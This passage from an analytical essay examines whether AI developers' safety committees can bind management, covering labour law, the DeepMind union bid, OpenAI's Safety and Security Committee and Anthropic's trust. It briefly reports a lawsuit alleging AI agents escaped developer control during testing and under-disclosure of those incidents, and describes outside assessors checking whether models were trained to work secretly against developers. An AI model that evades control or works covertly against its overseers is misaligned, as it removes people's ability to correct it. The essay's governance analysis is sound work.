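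If OpenAI's account is right, this was a disciplinary matter and no bypass route applies. If the researchers are right, it most resembles influencing who sits on a body, because management removed people who kept objecting. Either way, the dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to auditors at all, because those who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe. So far, though, the reports of fear come from the three researchers, who say former colleagues have told them about it.

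OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

### Why public cases give a distorted picture

These cases probably make AI developers seem more hostile to advice than they are, because journalists rarely hear about advice that management quietly follows. Suppose a safety committee gives 100 opinions and management follows 90 of them. If journalists hear about 2% of the opinions that management follows and half of those it rejects, they will report about two followed opinions and five rejected ones. Readers would conclude that management usually ignores the committee.

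Before OpenAI introduced parental controls, it asked some future members of its wellbeing council which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. OpenAI says their comments shaped the tone of the messages. The consultation received far less attention than the erotic mode. The advice was also easier to take, since a gentler message does not delay a product or reduce its sales.

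People who lose an argument also have more reason to speak publicly. An engineer who persuades her manager to fix a fault is unlikely to write an essay about it. David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, left in 2026 and criticised the company's safety culture in an essay for The Atlantic. *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) summarises the essay.

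Secrecy also hides conflicts. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's shares and that it would drop the clause. Some of those who signed may have kept similar conflicts to themselves.

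These cases do not show that OpenAI treats its advisers worse than its competitors do. OpenAI makes the best-known chatbot, so reporters watch it closely, and its former executives and directors had to answer questions under oath in Musk's lawsuit. Courthouse News reports that the jury watched recorded testimony from two former directors who had raised concerns about safety processes. A developer that nobody has sued could have overruled its safety committee just as often without the public finding out.

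## Can employees bargain over what an AI developer releases?

The advisers who objected at OpenAI and Axon could argue, go to the press or resign, but neither company had to negotiate with them. An employer with a recognised union must negotiate, but only over certain subjects, which in the United States, Britain and Germany do not normally include the decision to release a product.

Employees can still bargain over what a release does to their own work. They can also pressure the company over the release itself, whether or not they have a union.

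### The United States: product design is for management

Under American law, an employer must negotiate over pay, hours and other terms of employment if the union asks. These are called mandatory subjects, and most other lawful subjects are permissive. Under a 1958 Supreme Court ruling about the manufacturer Borg-Warner, either side may raise a permissive subject, but the other may refuse to discuss it, and neither may make an agreement on pay conditional on it. Mandatory subjects include some that people might not expect. In 1979 the Court decided that Ford had to bargain over the price of food in its factory canteen.

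The leading case on business decisions is *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), in which the Supreme Court let an employer close part of its business without bargaining over the closure. The company cleaned buildings, including a nursing home in Brooklyn. After a dispute with the home over the cleaning fee, it ended the contract and dismissed the roughly 35 employees it had there. Their union, which had recently won the right to represent them, asked to negotiate, but the company refused.

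The Court sorted management decisions by their connection to employment.

| Connection to employment | Examples | Must the employer bargain over the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Advertising, product type and design, financing | No |
| Almost entirely about employment | Order of layoffs, production quotas, work rules | Yes |
| Costs jobs, but management acts for reasons of profitability alone | Closing part of the business | Only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business |

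The release of an AI model looks like a decision about product type and design, so a union at an American developer could ask to discuss it but could not insist. Two dissenting judges objected that the Court's test considered management's interests and neglected those of workers. Neither the majority nor the dissent discussed people outside the company whom a product might harm, because the case concerned a cleaning contract that nobody expected to endanger the public.

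The employer must still bargain over how its decision affects employees, as it must over severance pay after a closure. If a developer wanted to launch a video model in June, a union could probably insist on talks about overtime in May, counselling for testers who watch violent clips all day, and the discipline an engineer might face for reporting a fault. These talks would not give the union a say over the launch date, but they could make a hurried launch awkward, because the company generally may not change pay or hours on its own while they continue.

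Some of the people who know most about a model may have no right to bargain. The National Labor Relations Act excludes supervisors, and the Supreme Court also excludes managerial employees, meaning those who make the employer's policy or put it into effect. In 1980 it held that professors at Yeshiva University were managerial employees because they effectively decided what the university taught and how. By the same reasoning, members of a safety committee might be excluded if the chief executive almost always accepts their recommendations.

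### Britain: pay, hours and holidays

A British employer that voluntarily recognises a union can bargain with it over anything they both choose. If the employer refuses recognition, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), a public body that can order it. Under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, recognition by this route covers pay, hours and holidays. Pensions do not count as pay. The employer and the union may agree to add other subjects, but the CAC cannot add them if the employer objects.

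The CAC can also set the procedure the two sides must follow when they negotiate, and a court can order an employer to follow it. An employer could therefore have to attend meetings about holidays and answer the union's claim, but it would not have to grant any extra holiday.

Union recognition has become easier to win. According to *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*, a government notice, a union no longer has to show that most workers in the group it wants to represent would probably support it. In a ballot, it needs only a majority of the votes cast. Until April 2026, the votes in favour also had to come from at least 40% of the group. In a group of 1,000, that meant at least 400 votes. Now, if 300 people vote, 151 are enough. The reform did not add to the subjects a recognised union has the right to bargain over.

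### Germany: the finance committee hears about products

A German works council has no joint say in what the company makes. Instead, Section 106 of the Works Constitution Act requires the employer to inform the finance committee fully and in good time about matters such as production and investment programmes, sales and new working methods, and to discuss these matters with the committee.

Suppose a developer in Munich with 150 employees plans to sell a model that summarises hospital records. The finance committee can ask what the project will cost, when it will launch and whether the company will need more staff. The company may withhold information if disclosing it would endanger trade secrets, and this could include much of what the committee needs to judge whether the model is safe. If the two sides disagree about what the company must disclose, a conciliation committee can settle that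 dispute, but it cannot decide whether the model goes on sale.

If the company wants its support staff to work on Sundays after the launch, it needs the works council's agreement or an arbiter's award. The council could use this requirement to ask for a later launch, but it would be bargaining with a right meant to protect employees' weekends.

### Why American employers cannot set up any committee they like

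A non-union American developer that sets up something like a works council risks violating Section 8(a)(2) of the National Labor Relations Act, which forbids an employer to dominate, interfere with or finance a labour organisation. Congress adopted the ban in 1935, after employers had used councils they controlled to keep independent unions out.

Under the Act, a labour organisation includes any committee in which employees take part and which exists, even partly, to deal with the employer about grievances, labour disputes, pay, hours or working conditions. The committee does not need elections, dues or a written constitution.

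The best-known case involved Electromation, an Indiana maker of electrical parts. After employees protested against changes to their pay and attendance bonuses in 1989, the company set up five committees of employees and managers on subjects including absenteeism, smoking and pay scales. Management chose the subjects, limited the number of members and paid them for their time. In 1992 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that the committees were labour organisations dominated by the company, and ordered Electromation to dissolve them. An appeals court upheld the order two years later.

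In a 1993 case about the chemical company DuPont, the Board explained what dealing with an employer means. The law applies to a group in which employees repeatedly make proposals and management accepts or rejects them, but not to a group that only collects ideas. The Board found that the law covered DuPont's committees on workplace safety.

An AI developer's safety committee works in much the same way, since management creates it, chooses its members and responds to its proposals. But it usually discusses questions such as whether a stranger could use a model to design a virus. These are neither grievances nor working conditions, so a committee that discusses only such questions probably falls outside the ban. OpenAI also describes the members of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) as company leaders, and the Act does not count supervisors as employees.

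A committee with power to decide may fall outside the ban too. In 2001 the Board allowed a Crown Cork & Seal can factory to have teams that could stop production and handle safety problems themselves. The teams exercised management's authority, so they were not dealing with management. By that reasoning, a developer would be legally safer giving its committee real power to stop a launch than asking for its opinion.

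Product safety and working conditions are hard to separate, which creates a risk for developers. The GPT-4o testers had one week. If they had told a committee that this was too little time to find the model's faults, they would have been discussing the product, but if they had added that nobody should have to work every evening that week, they would also have been discussing their hours. A committee that deals with working conditions falls under the Act even if that is only part of its job. No Board ruling seems to address an AI developer's safety committee, but a careful company lawyer would probably keep complaints about workload and retaliation off the agenda, so the committee would know less about the conditions in which its evidence was produced.

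### The Google DeepMind campaign

Staff at Google DeepMind in London are testing how far they can use British bargaining law to change what Google does with its AI. Their unions are using a law written for bargaining over pay, hours and holidays.

An earlier campaign at Google's British business had more conventional aims. Unite the Union's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* cited the mass layoffs of 2023, reorganisations, pay and disciplinary procedures. The unions took a case against Google UK to the CAC, which published it in November 2025. By spring 2026, Google still had no recognised union in Britain.

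The DeepMind campaign began in February 2025, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped a promise not to develop AI for purposes such as weapons. It grew in April 2026, after Google agreed to let the American military use its models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal.

In early May 2026, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that 98% of its members at DeepMind who voted had backed a bid for recognition. Nolan (2026) points out in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that only union members voted. The result therefore shows strong support within the union, but not how many DeepMind employees want a union.

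The staff behind the bid had four main demands, which Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the American military
- a return of the promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance
- an independent body to oversee ethics
- a right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds

The CWU and a second union, Unite, gave Google ten working days to respond. On 19 May the company declined to recognise them but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. That opened a negotiating period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend (Muvija M, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*). Google called the offer "a standard next step". It told staff by email that it would treat them the same whether or not they joined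 a union, according to tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*.

The talks produced no agreement, and on 12 November 2026 the two unions applied to the CAC on behalf of about 1,000 people in product-focused jobs. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED, gives both sides' accounts of the preceding months. John Chadfield of the CWU said that management had passed the matter to its personnel department, which treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google's spokesman said the company had acted in good faith throughout and had listened to employees both for and against a union. Nobody outside the meetings can check either account, and both could be true if Google attended every meeting and conceded nothing.

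By 1 December the ballot had not taken place. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article sympathetic to the union, described the vote as coming soon and put the number of eligible staff at 1,200. The organisers hoped that more than half of them would vote, although the law does not require that turnout.

An application does not guarantee recognition. The Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) first decides whether to accept it, and the union and the employer may then disagree about which employees the union would represent. The CAC had to settle that question in 13 cases in 2025–26 and accepted the union's proposal in nine, according to its *CAC Annual Report 2025 26*. The CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025, and more than a year later the CAC declared that the union was not entitled to it (*Recognition Decision*, 2026).

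### What recognition would give DeepMind's staff

If the unions win, Google will have to bargain with them over pay, hours and holidays. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that the unions' formal request covered only these subjects. However, the organisers told colleagues in November that they wanted "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". According to Steinhorn, Google's lawyers argue that bargaining cannot extend to which contracts and technologies employees work on, and they are right about compulsory bargaining.

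The table compares the demands with the British rules and with the likely position if a union in the United States made the same demands.

| Demand | Must Google bargain over it in Britain after a CAC order? | Could an American union insist on talks? |
|---|---|---|
| Better pay or longer holidays | Yes | Yes |
| A right to refuse work on moral grounds | No, unless Google agrees to include it | Probably, as a rule on work assignments and discipline |
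| An independent ethics body | No, unless Google agrees to include it | Probably not, if the body oversees products and customers |
| The old promise on weapons and surveillance | No, unless Google agrees to include it | Probably not |
| An end to use by Israel and the American military | No, unless Google agrees to include it | Probably not |

The right to refuse work is the most promising of the wider demands because Google could grant it without giving up a customer. If 20 engineers refused to work on a targeting system, the company could ask 20 others. The right would protect the consciences of those who used it, but it would stop a project only if too few people were willing to do the work.

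Recognition could still help with demands outside its legal scope. The unions would meet management regularly and could offer to accept a smaller pay rise in return for an ethics body, much as German councils have traded their say over holiday dates for better benefits. Google could refuse to discuss the trade, but it would then have to settle the pay claim with a disappointed workforce.

Google has a case for keeping its contracts out of these talks. It says it reviews government work against its AI principles, and that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Not all employees agree with the campaign. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who resigned over the contracts, said many colleagues thought the West needed military AI to defend itself against Russia and China, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit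 Over Gaza*. A union that won by a few votes would represent those colleagues too, though unions also bargain over pay for people who voted against them. Google's stronger argument is that a defence contract affects the public far more than staff, and the public cannot vote in a union ballot.

### Petitions, publicity and strikes

Employees have sometimes forced changes that they had no legal right to bargain over. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, an American military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. Google gave up the contract. But a 2026 petition with more than 600 signatures did not stop a new military deal.

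The later petition had fewer signatures, and Google had more reason to resist because several competitors had accepted similar terms. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had also weakened their position. One Google researcher described leverage as "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough" that the company drops them. A petition puts that kind of pressure on management only if management expects resignations, bad publicity or a strike to follow.

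Publicity achieved more on a smaller matter. When Liguori resigned in October 2026, she revealed that her contract forbade her ever to criticise Google. Nine days after her interview appeared, an executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. Google has also removed the lifelong ban from new employees' contracts, but IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* notes that existing contracts had not changed. An executive's assurance is weaker than a new contract because a successor could withdraw it. Even so, the concession removes an obstacle for anyone who wants to warn the public about a model. It also cost Google much less than giving up a military customer would have.

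DeepMind staff have discussed a stronger form of pressure, a "research strike" in which they would stop improving products such as Google's Gemini models. A British union can call a strike even if the employer does not recognise it, provided it ballots its members properly. But the law protects a strike only if the dispute is wholly or mainly about matters such as terms of employment, discipline or the allocation of work. A strike for the right to refuse weapons projects would probably qualify, but one to make Google cancel its contract with Israel might not, and Google could then ask a court to stop it. The unions therefore have a legal reason to present the dispute as one about employees' duties, even if most members care more about what happens in Gaza.

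In the United States, federal law protects workers who act together over their interests as employees, with or without a union. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover political appeals. It is less clear whether it covers protests against an employer's customers. In 2024, Google dismissed about 28 people after sit-ins against its cloud contract with Israel, and more in the following days. Google said the workers had disrupted its offices. HR NEWS reports that they complained to the National Labor Relations Board, with no public outcome so far.

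### The threat to leave OpenAI

The most successful staff letter at an AI developer did not come from a union. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, and three days later hundreds of employees wrote to the directors. They asked the whole board to resign, appoint new independent directors and bring back Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who had left in protest. They said they might otherwise leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary under the two men, where Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone at OpenAI.

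More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman. By 22 November the company had agreed to bring Altman back. Of the four directors behind the dismissal, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

OpenAI's board had the formal authority to choose the chief executive, but it could not run the company without its researchers. Almost all the employees threatened to leave at once, and they had other jobs waiting. They also had powerful allies, since Altman, Microsoft and other investors wanted much the same result. Google would find many of DeepMind's staff hard to replace, but they have none of these advantages in their dispute over military contracts.

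The letter helped remove directors from the one body that could overrule the chief executive. It did not ask for more safety tests or for any change to a release. Many employees also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If a safety committee recommended holding back a model just before such a sale, employees with shares to sell might well side with management.

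## What could make a safety committee's advice binding?

OpenAI's employees were able to bring back their chief executive in 2023 because nearly all of them could leave together. A safety committee of a few specialists doesn't have that power. Its advice binds the company only if somebody can enforce it, such as the other party to a contract, the directors or a public authority.

### Contracts with an outside board

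In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) compare internal boards, which consist of employees, with external ones. They consider it very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. The company controls the board's membership, its tasks and how long it exists. Management can promise to obey the board, but the board is part of the company and can hardly sue it for breaking the promise.

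An external board is a separate organisation, so the company can sign a contract with it. The contract might forbid the company to release a model without the board's approval and set a penalty for doing so. It might also let the company's directors override the board with the same majority. If 80% of the board voted against a launch, 80% of the directors would have to vote for it.

A contract cannot physically stop a launch, and Schuett and colleagues note that the worst legal consequence for a company that breaks one is liability. A developer that expects to earn €30 million by launching three weeks early can afford a €10 million penalty. Raising the penalty may not help, because American courts generally refuse to enforce one that far exceeds the other side's loss, and an ethics board loses no money when a company releases a model. A right to ask a court to halt the launch would serve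 the board better, provided the board learns of the launch in time.

In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board that could bind its company, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds a trust and appoints its trustees. The trust funds a separate company, which hires the board's members. Meta pays the trust several years in advance, so it cannot respond to an unwelcome ruling by immediately cutting off the board's funding.

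Rulings by Meta's Oversight Board on single posts bind Meta unless following them would break the law. The board also recommends changes to Meta's general rules, but Meta only has to reply publicly. In 2023 the board used both powers in a case about a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta had left the video online. The board ordered Meta to remove it, and Meta did. The board also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months, but Meta refused.

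By the Oversight Board's own count in 2025, Meta had implemented or reported progress on about three-quarters of more than 300 recommendations. That figure is generous because it includes partial changes and work still under way. It also counts a clearer notice to users the same as a new rule on political speech. When Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, the board could only criticise it afterwards for acting hastily.

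Giving a board the same power over AI releases would be harder. Meta can restore a deleted post in minutes, so a wrong ruling does little harm. A board would have to rule on a model before its release, and a mistake could cost the company months of sales or expose the public to a dangerous product. Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to accept such a board because it would reduce their own power. A board without a contract is also easy to close. In 2019, Google shut its outside advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests over two members.

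### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Directors already have legal power over management, so a company can make safety advice binding by having them enforce it. In December 2023 OpenAI gave its board the right to hold back a model that executives considered safe, The Straits Times reported. But such a right helps only if directors learn of the executives' decision and act before the launch.

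In May 2024 OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Its first members were three outside directors and six employees, including Sam Altman, according to The Irish Times. They had 90 days to evaluate the company's safeguards and report to the full board, so Altman was helping to judge precautions he was responsible for as chief executive. In September 2024 the employees left the SSC, which became a committee of directors under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI announced that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

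These powers became harder to remove in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities and could have opposed the plan, each obtained commitments before it went ahead. These commitments appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025).

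- The SSC belongs to the nonprofit. It can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model passes all the company's own risk thresholds.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the SSC "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security.
- Kolter may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the information that its directors regularly get.
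- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The nonprofit must tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to the SSC's authority.

OpenAI can rewrite its Preparedness Framework on its own, but it cannot quietly weaken its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), because the California memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing. A court in San Francisco settles disputes about the memorandum.

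The memorandum describes the SSC's power in two ways that could have different results. If the SSC must approve a release, the release waits until the committee answers, but if the SSC can only halt a release, it goes ahead unless the committee acts in time. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions count as safety and security. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far the approval right extends.

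In May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit, Kolter testified that the SSC had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, that its requests for more data had held up others, and that nobody had resisted. His testimony is better evidence of the committee's influence than the written rules, although we don't know which models he meant or whether OpenAI's leaders wanted to launch them on time. It also partly answers Weissman, a critic of the restructuring, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because the nonprofit had never been seen to impose its values on the business.

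The nonprofit could in principle dismiss the company's directors if they ignored the SSC, but Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, argued in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* that this power means little while the same people sit on both boards. In September 2026, Kolter was still the only director who sat on just the nonprofit's board. The agreements required a second such director by late October. The two directors OpenAI added in July joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

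The SSC may also lack the time to use its authority. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a committee with formal authority but little information leaves much of the real authority to whoever writes its briefing papers, which could be OpenAI's executives or its internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

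OpenAI could solve part of this problem with a rule that if leadership rejects the SAG's advice, the dispute goes to the SSC and the release waits for the SSC's vote. The SAG would still have no veto, but leadership could no longer overrule it alone.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic took a less direct approach by creating its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect directors, eventually a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors.

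The trust has no vote on individual releases. If its trustees objected to a model, they could tell the directors or elect new ones, but the model might have been on sale for months before a new board changed anything. Their influence therefore has to come before a release. A director elected by the trustees may ask harder questions about a launch than one chosen by investors.

The trust is therefore better suited to dealing with a company that takes too many risks year after year than with a dispute about next week's launch. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement.

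### What the law requires

California and the European Union regulate how AI developers manage severe risks, but neither obliges a company to follow its safety committee.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance and its use of outside evaluators. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. If a developer's framework said the company would not sell a dangerous model without its safety committee's consent, the state could enforce that commitment, but the company could remove it by publishing a new framework.

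The law gives developers little reason to write such a promise, because a company that makes fewer commitments has fewer it can be penalized for breaking. OpenAI can be penalized under SB 53 for breaking the framework it wrote for that law. The framework says only that the company "may" seek outside opinions. Not For Private Gain points out that it also omits the SAG's responsibility, under the Preparedness Framework, for deciding when a model has crossed a danger threshold. A cautious lawyer might have advised OpenAI to write this weaker framework even if the company fully intended to keep to the Preparedness Framework.

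SB 53 does more for individual members of a safety committee. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger to the authorities or to a manager who can act on it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports and pass them on to officers and directors. These rules partly make up for the lack of a works councillor's protection against dismissal. But SB 53's protection mainly concerns catastrophic risks, on the scale that OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers. A tester who thinks a chatbot is bad for lonely teenagers would probably have to rely on other laws for protection.

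The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must make a board committee or another suitable body responsible for overseeing the most serious risks. OpenAI gives this role to the directors of its Irish subsidiary. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation of many models, and signatories may not retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about severe risks. A company must find the remaining risk acceptable before it releases a model, but it makes that judgment itself. The European Commission can overrule the company by demanding that it restrict or withdraw a model, but this does not give the committee any more power.

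Outside audits, which Illinois lawmakers have taken up in SB 315, could show whether a developer follows its own rules, but they would not add to those rules. If a company's framework lets its leaders ignore the safety committee, an auditor would have to report that leaders who did so had complied with the framework.

A state can also use older laws. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company over the attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta wants a court to order the company to stop the alleged practices. Such an order could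 bind OpenAI more firmly than any internal committee. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the company objects that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major developer has found.

### Outside evaluators inside OpenAI

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work as "embedded assessors" of its models. The arrangement gives the assessors access to evidence but no say over releases.

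Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

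Depending on the task, the assessors may see some unreleased models, training data, source code, monitoring records and technical documents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blog thezvi quotes a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour.

Apollo's publishing terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the cuts affect its report. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Transluce may not publish its results on models that only OpenAI uses.

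Apollo's terms improve on some earlier arrangements. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers also decided which of their private information METR could disclose. A company will find it harder to hide a bad result if it has to justify each deletion and lets the evaluator mention it.

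Critics compare the arrangement with Altman's pledge in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. OpenAI approves those employees in advance, and Apollo's assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts them. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to take back.

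OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to more employees. A company has good reasons not to let outsiders read every message, since Slack may contain medical details or customers' secrets. But an assessor who must name her sources before hearing from them will have trouble learning about a problem that management doesn't know about or doesn't want to discuss.

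The first assessments also don't cover whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures, as thezvi points out. This is the most important question for a safety committee. Transluce may come closer to answering it in early 2027, when it hopes to study how test results affect release decisions. Its findings would have the most influence if the SSC received them in full, because the SSC can stop a launch.

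The four questions give very different answers for these bodies.

| Body | Who chooses its members? | Must management ask it first? | Can it delay the decision? | What happens if it disagrees? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board: single posts | The trustees, usually from candidates the board proposes | No, it reviews decisions Meta has already made | No | Meta must follow the ruling |
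| Meta's Oversight Board: policy advice | The same | No | No | Meta replies publicly and decides |
| OpenAI: SSC | The nonprofit's board | Apparently, under its approval right | Yes | The company must wait or add safeguards |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees choose their successors | No | No | The trust can elect other directors |
| OpenAI: embedded assessors | OpenAI chooses the organisations | No | No | They can publish, within the agreed limits |

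### The case against binding powers

Binding advice can help management, even when its adviser is too cautious. In Crawford and Sobel's model, management discounts what a cautious adviser tells it, so information gets lost. If she sets the precautions herself, nothing gets lost, but management has to accept her extra caution, b. Its average loss is then

b² − 2b³/3

The second term is there because precautions cannot exceed the maximum of 1. With b = 0.1, letting the adviser decide reduces management's loss by 89% compared with having no adviser, whereas her advice alone reduces it by 63%. With b = 0.2, the figures are 58% and 27%. But with b = 0.4, letting her decide increases the loss by 41%. A company should therefore give up control only to people who want roughly what it wants. The calculation does not include the interests of the public, which may prefer the more cautious adviser.

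The model also leaves out practical objections. A veto can make it less clear who is responsible for a decision. At present OpenAI's leaders have to answer for the risks they accept, but if a committee had approved an AI system that later caused a disaster, they could blame the committee. Schuett and colleagues also warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect an ethics board to catch their mistakes. This is most dangerous when the board has time only for a superficial check. Requiring executives to sign their own risk assessment as well would make it harder for them to shift responsibility to the committee.

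Speed is another problem. Meta's Oversight Board normally has to give its members eight weeks' notice of an in-person meeting, but only two days' notice of an online one. An AI developer may have to replace a faulty safeguard within hours. Requiring the committee's consent only for releases, and not for repairs or withdrawals, would do less harm in an emergency. The company would also have to decide whether a release should go ahead when too few members attend to vote. The release would be blocked if the rules required the committee's approval, but not if they only let the committee vote to stop it.

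The more power a committee has, the more management gains by filling it with friends. A company that funds the committee can also use the money to pressure its members. Schuett and colleagues suggest funding the board indirectly, letting it choose its later members, and banning the removal of members for their decisions. They also raise the idea of a central organisation to oversee such boards, because a board that appoints its own successors and controls a company's products may answer to nobody.

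Directors also have legal duties that they cannot simply delegate to a committee of experts. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the board manages the company unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. In 2024 a court there struck down a contract that required a company's board to get its founder's approval for many decisions. The state legislature then changed the law to allow such contracts with shareholders. OpenAI's nonprofit is a shareholder, which makes the SSC's approval right easier to defend legally. An outside ethics board would probably need a place in the company's charter, or its own shares like those Anthropic's trust holds.
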